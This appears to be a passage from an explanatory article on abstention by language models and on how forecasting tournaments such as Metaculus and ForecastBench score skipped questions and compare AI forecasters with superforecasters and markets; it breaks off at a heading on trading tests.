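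The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, which includes asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise. A small language model judged the replies and was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked. The 20 tested models did nearly perfectly on one set of unknowable questions, but some almost never abstained on medical questions with missing details. Llama models with 405 billion parameters did hardly better than those with 8 billion. The main error of most models was answering when they should have abstained. They rarely abstained on answerable questions, so they lost few right answers.

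Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented missing information, and sometimes expressed doubt while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer raised their accuracy on answerable problems but generally reduced abstention further.

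Tülu 3, a series of open models, has a public version from each stage of training, which helps narrow down the cause. Abstention fell after the stage that rewards answers a program can check. This fits the argument about grading, since that reward gives no credit for pointing out that a problem lacks information.

More recent models vary widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* tested eight models from 2026, all at high reasoning effort, on 194 questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had four possible answers and came in two versions, one that included the correct answer and one that didn't. The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns are estimates from the published scores.

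| Model | Abstained, right option present | Abstained, right option missing | Right, when present | Selective accuracy, when present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 40% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 44% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 56% | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% | 58% |

Astra declined nearly two thirds of the questions when the right option was present, but it was right on 92% of those it answered. Sol answered almost everything and got far more right in total. If Astra could have answered at least as many questions correctly as Sol, it missed at least 24 right answers per 100 questions by abstaining. The study counts every abstention as false when the right option was present, but a model that can't identify that option may do well to abstain when errors are harmful.

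If a model really knew the answers it got right, it should have abstained on those questions once the right option was removed. Astra had answered about 34% of questions correctly and Fable 5.1 had answered 44% correctly, but each model's abstention rate rose by only 11 percentage points. Sol's rose by 2 points. In most of these cases, the models seem to have picked the most plausible remaining option instead of noticing that none was right.

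The increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some options marked wrong may be defensible.

### Do models adjust to a stated penalty?

Open rubrics work only if a model can change how often it abstains when the penalty changes. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. But they still abstained too little, and at 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that declined every question would have.

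Small open models respond much less to changes in the confidence threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. With a threshold of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase made them abstain slightly less often.

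Many individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that answers a question when it must be 90% sure should also answer it when it only has to be 50% sure. One version broke this rule, for these or other pairs of thresholds, on 40% of questions, and the average was 13.5%.

The models declined many questions they would have got right. With the added line and a 50% threshold, they answered about 7 of every 100 questions and got 6 right. If they had answered every question, they would have got about 47 right. One version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, seemed to treat 483 of 500 questions as too uncertain to answer, but it got 32% of them right when it had to answer.

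Moon then applied the threshold outside the model. The model answered each question and estimated its chance of being right, and Moon adjusted these estimates using questions with known answers. A simple rule released the answer if the adjusted estimate was above 50%. The system answered 46 of every 100 questions, about 33 of them correctly. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the models' own choices of which to answer were not clearly better or worse than choices based on these estimates. When left to choose, the models therefore lost right answers mainly because they answered so few questions.

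The threshold had little effect even when Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be right. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means answering only when that likelihood exceeds it, the models averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B, which is somewhat larger, scored 0.46, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstentions on real questions by only 3.4 points.

Larger models can also follow a threshold only partly. Moon notes that in experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even with a threshold of 10%. A change in wording can make a model decline many more questions without changing its ability to answer them, so anyone using abstentions to decide which model should take a question needs to know how the instructions were worded.

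### Training models to abstain

Developers can train a model to abstain, or train a separate selector to check its answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares these two approaches using Qwen3-14B. The table gives results per 100 trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
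| Trained with a penalty that matched the threshold | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Trained with a fixed penalty | 31.9 | 14.4 | 53.7 |
| Filter using the model's own calibrated confidence | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Separate trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

The selector released more right answers than the confidence filter. Compared with the untrained model, it still gave about 19 fewer right answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones. Training the model with a matching penalty led to 24 fewer right answers and 28 fewer wrong ones, which is only a little better than declining questions at random.

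The training method, reinforcement learning, can prevent the penalty from affecting what the model learns. The model produced eight responses to each question. A right answer earned 1 − *τ*, a wrong answer −*τ* and an abstention 0, where *τ* was the threshold. The method then compared each response's reward with the average reward of the others. If all eight responses were answers, each reward included the same −*τ*, which cancelled out in the comparison. The model could still learn to prefer right answers to wrong ones, but the threshold affected training only if some of the eight responses were abstentions.

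Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% barely changed the trained models' coverage, which fell by 2.0 points in the version with matching penalties and by 2.2 points in the version with a fixed penalty. The two versions' scores did not differ reliably across three training runs. Other reinforcement learning methods might work better.

On the second set of factual questions, where the selector scored below always abstaining, 34% of the answers it released at the 85% threshold were wrong, more than twice the 15% the threshold should allow. Automatic marking may have exaggerated such errors because it counted an answer as right only if it matched an accepted wording. A reviewer checked a selected sample from both question sets and judged that 40 of the 62 responses marked wrong were actually right. The sample wasn't random, so it can't be used to estimate the overall marking error, but the selector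 still beat the confidence filter on the trivia questions after corrections.

Moon tried a different method, training OLMo 3 on examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The results were mixed. The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more than at 50%. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, but at 75% it scored no better than if it had declined every question.

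The first version's tendency to abstain was also fragile. At the 75% threshold it answered about 1% of questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered more than 90%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at the 75% threshold than it would have by always abstaining, though this was a single run. Moon also cites experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues in which separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. Training a model for one known penalty may therefore be easier than teaching it to adjust to any penalty a user states.

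## What does choosing questions do to forecasting tournaments?

In a forecasting tournament, people or AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events, and their forecasts are scored once the outcomes are known. Entrants can usually skip questions. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

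Forecasters can lower, and so improve, their average Brier score just by picking questions that are nearly settled. A well-calibrated forecaster can expect a score of about 0.05 on questions where they are 95% sure, but 0.24 on questions where they are 60% sure. *An IRT forecasting model* criticizes average Brier scores because they can go up or down with the events a person chooses.

A forecaster also has less need to abstain than a model taking a trivia test. Someone who knows little about an election can show this by giving a probability near 50%, or near the rate at which similar candidates have won. Skipping the question hides that uncertainty, and the main reasons to skip are often to save effort or protect a score.

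### Question choice as evidence of skill

In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) added question choice to a statistical model of forecasting skill to test whether good and bad forecasters choose questions differently. They found that good forecasters tend to choose more questions, and that these choices were useful for estimating skill even when the model already included the forecasts.

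Their approach comes from item response theory, a set of methods that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, had already adapted it to forecasts. In simplified form, their model is

*y* = *b* + *λθ* + *e*.

Here *y* is the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, converted to a scale on which 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The question's easiness is *b*, and the forecaster's skill is *θ*, measured in standard deviations from the average. *λ* is how much skill helps on that question, and *e* covers everything else. Easiness also depends on timing, because a question about Friday's weather is easier on Thursday than on Monday. With *t* days left, the model sets

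*b* = *b*₀ + (*b*₁ − *b*₀) × exp(−*b*₂*t*),

where *b*₁ is the easiness just before the outcome, *b*₀ is the easiness far in advance, and *b*₂ controls how quickly one gives way to the other.

Suppose that *λ* is 0.4, an easy question has a *b* of 0.5 and a hard one has a *b* of −0.5. A forecaster one standard deviation above average would typically assign the true outcome a probability of 82% on the easy question and 46% on the hard one. A forecaster one standard deviation below average would typically assign it 54% and 18%. If the better forecaster answers only hard questions and the worse one only easy questions, their Brier scores are about 0.29 and 0.21, so the worse forecaster looks better. The model can correct this as long as enough other people answered both kinds of question.

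Merkle and colleagues tested the model on forecasts about world politics from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They hid 30% of the forecasts and predicted them from the rest. The full model explained about 43% of the variation in the hidden forecasts. A model based only on which question each forecast was for explained about 15%, and one based only on who made it explained about 5%. Knowing the question therefore helped more than knowing the forecaster in predicting how good a forecast would be.

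The model also gave more stable estimates from short records. When Merkle and colleagues used it to estimate people's skill from ten forecasts and again from 66 others, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.73. The correlation was 0.48 for average Brier scores and 0.59 for Brier scores adjusted for how well other people did on each question. These figures compare each measure only with itself, so they don't show that the model is better at predicting future Brier scores. The model rewards bold forecasts that turn out right but only lightly penalizes those that turn out wrong, so a forecaster who knew this might gain by exaggerating.

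The earlier model assumed that forecasts were missing at random. The researchers doubted that this was true of all 1,593 participants, so they used only the 241 who had answered nearly all of 133 binary questions. The 2017 study instead treats participants' choices of which questions to answer as data. If good forecasters answer more questions, a short record is weak evidence of lower skill, and filling its gaps with average scores would be too generous.

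People who spend more time on forecasting may both answer more questions and research each one better, so the finding that good forecasters answer more questions doesn't show that they pick the ones on which they have an edge. Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could be used to encourage participation. But if forecasters knew that answering more questions raised their estimated skill, bad forecasters would have a reason to answer more too, which might weaken the model.

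### Scoring rules that reward skipping

To rank people who have answered different questions, the forecasting website Metaculus uses a *peer score*, which compares each forecast with the others on the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it as the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else, multiplied by 100. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The peer scores on any question add up to zero, and a positive score means the forecast was better than the others on average.

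Metaculus reports that when designing its rankings, it first tried ranking people by average peer score, but the apparent winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. This is another example of the winner's curse. If 1,000 people were equally good and luck gave each person's score on a question a standard deviation of 30 points, the luckiest person would average about +49 after four questions each, but only about +7 after 200.

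Metaculus then tried requiring at least 30 questions. The winners had all answered between 30 and 40, and when the minimum changed, the number of questions winners had answered changed with it. Anyone one question short of the minimum was excluded. The final rule has no minimum, but it adds imaginary questions with a score of zero to any record shorter than 40 questions. The table applies these rules and Metaculus's tournament rules to three invented forecasters.

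| Ranking rule | 4 questions, average +60 | 32 questions, average +25 | 200 questions, average +15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Average, with a minimum of 30 questions | Not ranked | 25 | 15 |
| Average, filled up to 40 questions with zeros | 6 | 20 | 15 |
| Sum | 240 | 800 | 3,000 |
| Share of prize money, using squared sums | 0.6% | 6.6% | 92.8% |

Filling with zeros keeps lucky newcomers off the top of the ranking, but experienced forecasters still have a reason to skip questions. Someone who averages +20 over 40 questions and expects +10 on the next one would expect answering it to lower their average to 19.8, even though they also expect to beat the other forecasters. Metaculus acknowledges that people who care only about this ranking may avoid some questions. One of its ideas is to let forecasters declare, before their first forecast on a question, whether that question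 will count toward their ranking. This would bring in more forecasts, but the ranking would depend just as much on which questions forecasters choose.

Late entry causes a similar problem. Metaculus averages scores over a question's whole lifetime and counts the time before someone's first forecast as zero, so a forecaster who joins halfway through and averages +20 from then on gets +10. Metaculus has considered giving such questions less weight instead, which would make this forecaster's average +20.

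Tournaments on the site rank people by the sum of their peer scores, and a skipped question counts as zero. A forecaster therefore gains by answering any question on which they expect to beat the others, even slightly, and by skipping those on which they expect to do worse. This is the deferral rule (answering only when one expects to do better than the alternative), with the other forecasters as the alternative.

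Each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their summed score, so doubling the sum quadruples the prize before allowing for what others earn. Metaculus says that squaring encourages people to answer every question and to answer early. It also makes luck more valuable. If a forecaster averages *m* points on *n* independent questions, with a standard deviation of *s* points on each, the expected square of their total is

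*n*²*m*² + *ns*².

The last term comes entirely from chance. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, it makes up 47% of the total over ten questions but only 3% over 300. In a short tournament, a forecaster might gain by exaggerating, because bigger swings raise *s*. Metaculus describes the rule as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, meaning that honest forecasts do best.

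A peer score also depends on who else answered. Suppose three people give probabilities of 90%, 70% and 50% to an event that happens. Their peer scores are about +42, +4 and −46. If the person who said 50% had skipped the question, the person who said 70% would have scored −25. If the person who said 90% had skipped it instead, the person who said 70% would have scored +34. Peer scores adjust for hard questions but not for strong opponents, so a forecaster who picks questions that attract experts can look worse than an equally good one who picks questions that attract beginners.

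Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, propose a much harsher rule that treats a missing forecast as the worst possible error. On their version of the Brier score, a missing forecast gets a penalty of 2 points, while a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question gets 0.5. Nobody can gain by skipping questions under this rule. But the score then partly measures participation, and a good forecaster who misses a week could rank below someone who guesses 50% every day.

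### Bots with incomplete records

Metaculus also runs tournaments for *bots*, AI systems that research questions and submit forecasts without human help. According to Metaculus, 173 bots took part in its spring 2026 tournament, which had 297 scored questions. Metaculus scored each bot's forecast at a single moment, so bots gained nothing by updating later. The winner, GreeneiBot2, answered 288 questions and had an average score of about +19.

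Ranked by summed score, a bot called winstonBot came 21st after answering 137 questions, and one called futuresearch came 41st after answering 51. Both would have been in the top five by average score. To reach the top ten by summed score, futuresearch would have needed an average of about +74, nearly four times the winner's average. Metaculus accepts these lower rankings because a high average over so few questions may be luck, and because ranking by sums gives builders a reason to supply more evidence.

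It is unclear why those bots missed so many questions. A bot that entered late, broke down or picked its questions could have the same number of forecasts. Picking questions could bias the bot's average, whereas random gaps wouldn't. The dates of its forecasts would help distinguish these cases, because a late start or a long outage leaves one continuous gap, while deliberate selection would more likely leave gaps in certain topics.

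Technical failures do happen. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 people who had built prize-winning bots. Some had set up email alerts for failures, but one builder said their bot sometimes made no forecast and reported no error. The tournament also has a time limit for each question, and the builder of one of the best bots had added switches that shut down parts of its research as the limit approached.

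For a bot without such switches, these failures might fall mostly on hard questions, because a question that requires a long search is more likely to exceed the time limit than one with an obvious answer. The bot's average would then be too high even though nobody chose which questions to skip.

When a tournament ranks bots by their total score, builders of good bots have little reason to make them skip questions. The builder of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in the spring tournament, estimated that missing ten questions meant about 150 fewer points, or 15 per question. A weak bot with negative expected scores would do better to abstain, but most builders want their bots to win, and this evidence doesn't show that any builder used that strategy.

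A bot can also look better than it is when it is compared with people who skipped questions. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which was open to the public, a bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd out of 1,130 people. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than 75% of the questions, so everyone ahead of it was in that smaller group.

| Metaculus Cup | Bot's rank | Among all participants | Among those who answered over 75% |
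|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | Top 7% of 551 | Top 73% of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd | Top 4% of 539 | Top 55% of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd | Top 3% of 1,130 | Top 61% of 54 |

The bots did better relative to all participants with each tournament, but the last improvement came from a doubling in the number of participants, most of whom answered too few questions to accumulate a high score. The spring bot did slightly worse than the fall one against regular participants. Three results can't establish a trend either way, because the first two bots both used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the questions and opponents changed each time.

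### Bots against professionals

Comparisons are more reliable when everyone answers the same questions. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of ten leading bots. It picked those bots by their scores on the questions the professionals didn't answer, to avoid the winner's curse.

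In 2026, the bots scored −1.25 points per question relative to the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous comparison, from the second quarter of 2025, they scored −20.03, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. The professionals did better on 64% of the 2026 questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The 2026 score is consistent with a small lead for either side, so it doesn't prove that they are equally good.

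Nine of the ten individual professionals still had a higher summed score than any bot. But missing forecasts affect this ranking too. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut came 15th by summed score because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. By average score, it would have come fifth, ahead of six of the professionals. Its 95% interval runs from about 11 to 35 points, which is wide enough to include every professional's average.

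Metaculus also tested how many bots to combine. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Performance fell as the team grew beyond ten, then levelled off at around 50 bots. The differences among the smaller teams could easily be due to chance, but the largest teams were clearly worse. This fits the theory that weaker voters should sometimes abstain, although here an organizer removed the weaker bots instead of the bots choosing to abstain.

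The teams ranked bots by overall score, which could exclude a bot that is excellent on a few topics and poor on the rest. Metaculus suggests studying combinations of strong bots that complement one another. A team could also include each bot only on the questions where it is likely to beat the others, but Metaculus didn't test this.

### How ForecastBench handles missing forecasts

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with consistently excellent records in earlier tournaments. It releases new questions every two weeks. Half are *market questions*, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices.

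Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, required every model to answer every question. They filled in 50% for any dataset question left blank. For blank market questions, they filled in the crowd's forecast from the day the answers were due, partly so that models couldn't gain an advantage by copying it from a website. They acknowledged that some might find this too generous. A model less accurate than the crowd could have improved its score by leaving every market question blank, although the top models answered everything.

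By August 2026 the rules were stricter. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that a model must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that missing forecasts count as 50%. A forecaster who believes an event has probability *p*, and forecasts *p*, expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, so no forecaster can expect to gain by skipping a question, however little they know about it.

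Gaps due to technical failures can still lower a model's ranking. If a model would score 0.10 with complete answers but fails to answer a random 5% of the questions, its score worsens to about 0.108. The difference is small, but in October 2025 only 0.02 separated the best model from the superforecasters.

### Adjusting for different questions

The coverage rule makes models answer nearly all the questions in a round, but it can't make them answer questions from before the models existed. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ordinary Brier scores worked while all forecasters had the same questions, but not once new models arrived. The paper therefore adjusts each score for the question's difficulty.

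For a market question, difficulty is measured by the Brier score of the market's own forecast, which is subtracted from the forecaster's score. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.15 on a question where the market scored 0.20, and another scores 0.04 where the market scored 0.02. Their adjusted scores are −0.05 and +0.02. The first forecaster made the larger error but did better relative to the market. The published scores add the same constant to everyone's adjusted score.

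Dataset questions have no market forecast, so ForecastBench estimates difficulty from the forecasters' results:

Brier score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + chance.

Two forecasters who never answered the same question can be compared through a third who shared questions with each of them. If model B beats a group of people by 0.02 on shared questions in 2024, and model C beats model B by 0.01 on shared questions in 2025, then C is estimated to be 0.03 better than the people. This assumes that B was equally good in both years, which may be false because a model's knowledge goes out of date. ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate question difficulty more than a year after its training data ends.

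The Forecasting Research Institute tested the adjustment in simulations, where it knew each forecaster's true skill. Dominus reports that it compared the true ranking with the rankings from four scoring methods, using rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Scoring method | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score, which compares forecasts with a reference forecast | 0.78 |
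| Ordinary Brier score | 0.64 |

The gap between the first and last rows suggests that question difficulty can badly distort a ranking when forecasters answer different sets of questions. However, these forecasters were simulated, so they behaved as their designers expected. Some scenarios included questions that were unusually hard or easy for forecasters compared with the market, but real forecasters may depart from the assumptions in other ways.

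### The dispute over parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from the company Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

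A test may find no clear difference because it has too little data. The institute warned that many of the confidence intervals overlapped and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also noted that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that its statistical comparison becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to such comparisons. In April 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that people had answered one set of questions in mid-2024 and that AI systems were answering entirely different ones. It called the difficulty adjustment a serious attempt to solve this problem, but said it still relied partly on extrapolation. After the July announcement, the company's *Not So Fast* repeated the objection, describing the human results as a snapshot rather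 than "a live competitor".

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters' reputation, but the facts behind this objection aren't in dispute. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that GPT-4.5, then the best model, had answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters. Their relative accuracy was known only through intermediate models.

If the market is easier to beat on some questions than on others, comparing groups that answered different market questions would be biased. Dominus found such a difference across 423,396 forecasts. When the market's Brier score on a question was 0.10 higher (worse), the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. Forecasters therefore look better relative to the market on questions where the market is less accurate, and a group that happened to get more of those questions would gain an unearned advantage.

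The superforecasters don't seem to have gained an advantage from their mix of questions. Their adjusted score on market questions was −0.0173, slightly better than the market's. Dominus estimated how the scores of strong forecasters vary with the market's level of certainty, then corrected for the mix of questions the superforecasters answered. This improved their score slightly, to −0.0179. The correction accounts only for how close each market price was to 50%, so it could miss other differences between the 2024 and 2026 questions.

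The small number of questions is a bigger weakness, and adjusting for difficulty cannot correct it. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been resolved by August 2026, while some AI systems had more than 3,000. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, which was 0.0047 better than the superforecasters'. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' score alone was more than seven times as wide as that gap.

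The published scores are also hard to compare over time. In March 2026, ForecastBench switched to the *Brier Index*, which runs from 0 to 100. Always forecasting 50% scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* notes that the change left the ranking the same but slightly shifted the projected date of parity. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traces the fall to the constant that ForecastBench adds to everyone's adjusted score. The constant rose as harder questions entered the pool. Someone who compared a model's August score with the superforecasters' April score would wrongly conclude that the model was far behind.

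Good Judgment also objects to how the superforecasters worked. They forecast mostly alone and made few updates, whereas its own projects use teams that discuss questions and revise their answers. Matching the 2024 group would therefore not mean matching the best that people can do. Good Judgment also complains that anyone could answer some of the questions from sports or climate records, and that AI systems may copy market prices.

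The Metaculus tournament avoids the main problem, because its bots and professionals answered the same 99 questions in the same period. *Not So Fast* reports that Metaculus's professionals beat AI systems "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition. They did in most earlier tournaments, but their margin in spring 2026 was only 1.25 points and could have been due to chance. The spring result supports the claim that the best AI systems have come close to expert forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

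The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. If people and current models answer the same questions at the same time, researchers can compare them without estimating how hard the questions are. Good Judgment argues that another one-off round would solve the problem only temporarily, because later models would again be compared with old human forecasts. It would prefer a continuing competition in which both sides can update their predictions.

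## Do AI forecasters know when they can beat a market?

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents implies a probability of about 50%. Forecasters who think the price is right can abstain by not trading, while those who trade are betting that they have an edge over the people who set the price. Markets therefore test edge more directly than most tournaments, where a forecaster without one can still earn a good Brier score.

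### Why a willing counterparty is bad news

In 1982, the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that private information alone gives rational people no reason to trade. This *no-trade theorem* assumes that the traders started with the same beliefs, have nothing else to gain from trading, and know all this about one another.

Suppose a buyer and a seller each privately see a random number from 0 to 100, and an event's percentage chance is the average of the two. Someone proposes a trade at 50 cents. A buyer who ignores the seller's reasoning would accept with any number above 50. But if the seller accepts only with a number below 50, the seller's number averages 25, so the buyer needs more than 75 to profit. A seller who realizes this knows that the buyer's number averages 87.5, and should accept only with a number below 12.5. The buyer then needs more than 93.75, and so on until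 neither will trade.

Real markets have trades because people also trade for fun, to insure against risks, or because they are overconfident. In 1985, Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom modelled a dealer who quotes prices to everyone, including people who know more. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event with a 50% chance happens, 20% of traders already know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. A dealer who buys and sells at 50 cents breaks even on average with the uninformed traders but loses 50 cents to each informed one. To break even overall, the dealer must sell at 60 cents and buy at 40. The dealer then loses 40 cents to each informed trader and gains an average of 10 cents from each uninformed trader, and there are four times as many uninformed traders.

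The gap between the two prices is called the *spread*. In this market, a forecaster should buy only if they believe the event is more than 60% likely. An AI system can also act as the dealer. If it makes a standing offer to trade, better-informed traders are most likely to accept when the offer is a mistake.

### How much to trust a disagreement

Suppose a model believes that an event has a 60% chance, the price is 50 cents, and trading costs 3 cents per contract. The model expects to gain 7 cents by buying. But past data show that when it disagrees with the market, the truth is on average only a fifth of the way from the price to its estimate. Its corrected belief is

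50% + 0.2 × (60% − 50%) = 52%.

A contract is therefore worth only 2 cents more than its price. This doesn't cover the cost of trading, so the model should abstain. With this weight, it should trade only if its forecast differs from the price by more than 15 points. The correction is the same as the shrinkage that counters the winner's curse, except that it pulls the forecast toward the market price instead of the average.

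*When Do Language Models Add Value?* derives the weight that gives the lowest Brier score:

*w* = average of (*p* − *m*)(*y* − *m*) / average of (*p* − *m*)²,

where *p* is the model's probability, *m* is the market's, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The study estimated such weights for four open models that had no web search. The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of markets and forecasting crowds with the fewest participants, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. At a weight of 0.03, practically no disagreement is large enough to cover a 3-cent cost.

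A model's forecast can deserve some weight even if the model is less accurate than the market. The best of the four models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts, which came from markets, crowds and statistical methods. Adding the models' forecasts still improved the existing ones by 3.35%, though the gain on Polymarket, a large real-money market, was too small to distinguish from chance. Showing the models the existing forecast roughly halved what they could add to it, perhaps because they imitated it. Their stated confidence didn't predict when they would beat the existing forecast, so their weight has to be based on past results.

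### The price-copying baseline

A forecaster who copies the market price has no edge over the market but can still do well on a leaderboard. ForecastBench supplies a price from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst who published the code for the calculations, estimates that copying this price would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index in August 2026. 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored that or lower. ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so the typical one would have scored higher by copying the price unchanged.

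Dominus also tested each of 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. The correction is necessary because, with so many entries, some will look better by luck. Two entries, Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median forecast, appeared to beat the market, but Dominus estimates that luck alone would produce about two.

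Other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis, so it is fairer to test them without the correction. If they had no edge, results as good as theirs would occur about 0.4% of the time for Cassi and 1.7% for the superforecasters. The comparison also puts every entry at a slight disadvantage, because it uses the price on the due date, which was more accurate than the older price that ForecastBench supplied.

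The average forecaster did worse than the market even where the market was least certain, though its disadvantage was smallest there. The difference in Brier score between the most and least certain markets was 0.035 for all entries and 0.013 for the 90 strongest. About half of the questions had prices within 5 cents of $0 or $1, so a forecaster that could choose its questions might start by skipping those.

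### What forecasts add to the price

ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment already measures edge on market questions by subtracting the market's Brier score from each forecaster's. This shows whether anyone beat the market, but if all forecasters answer the same questions, it doesn't change their ranking, because the same number is subtracted from every score. Suppose the market averages 0.10 and two forecasters average 0.11 and 0.13. Their adjusted scores are 0.01 and 0.03, so neither beat the market and the first forecaster is still ahead of the second.

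*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) proves this and confirms it in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. If forecasters answer different questions, ranking them by edge can give a different order, but only because the market did better on some sets of questions than on others.

The preprint, by the forecasting developer Vaticinus, instead measures how much a forecast improves a prediction that already uses the price. Leading models improved the log score by about 0.001 per question, with no upward trend from 2024 to 2026. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09. If a prediction gave the true outcome a 60% probability, an improvement of 0.09 would raise that to about 66%, and an improvement of 0.001 would raise it to 60.06%. The human figure comes from 23 people in a single round, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

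Vaticinus builds competing systems and may have an interest in showing that ordinary models add little, but other evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. In Murphy (2026), *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a system that searches the web scored 2.3 Brier Index points above the crowd or market forecast on 200 ForecastBench questions. Two rival systems scored slightly below it. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a test this small could easily miss a modest advantage.

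Specialized systems may add more. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system was less accurate than the market on heavily traded questions, but that combining the two was more accurate than either alone. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found a similar gain in markets on what companies will say in earnings calls. These results show that adding a forecast to the market price can improve accuracy, but not that a system can identify when to trade.

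Combining model forecasts with the market's doesn't always help. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave four recent models the same search results for 144 questions from real markets. At the last forecast before each event, the market's Brier score was 0.176. Giving the models' average forecast a weight of one fifth worsened it to 0.179, so even the cautious weight in the worked example would have been slightly too high.

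### Trading tests

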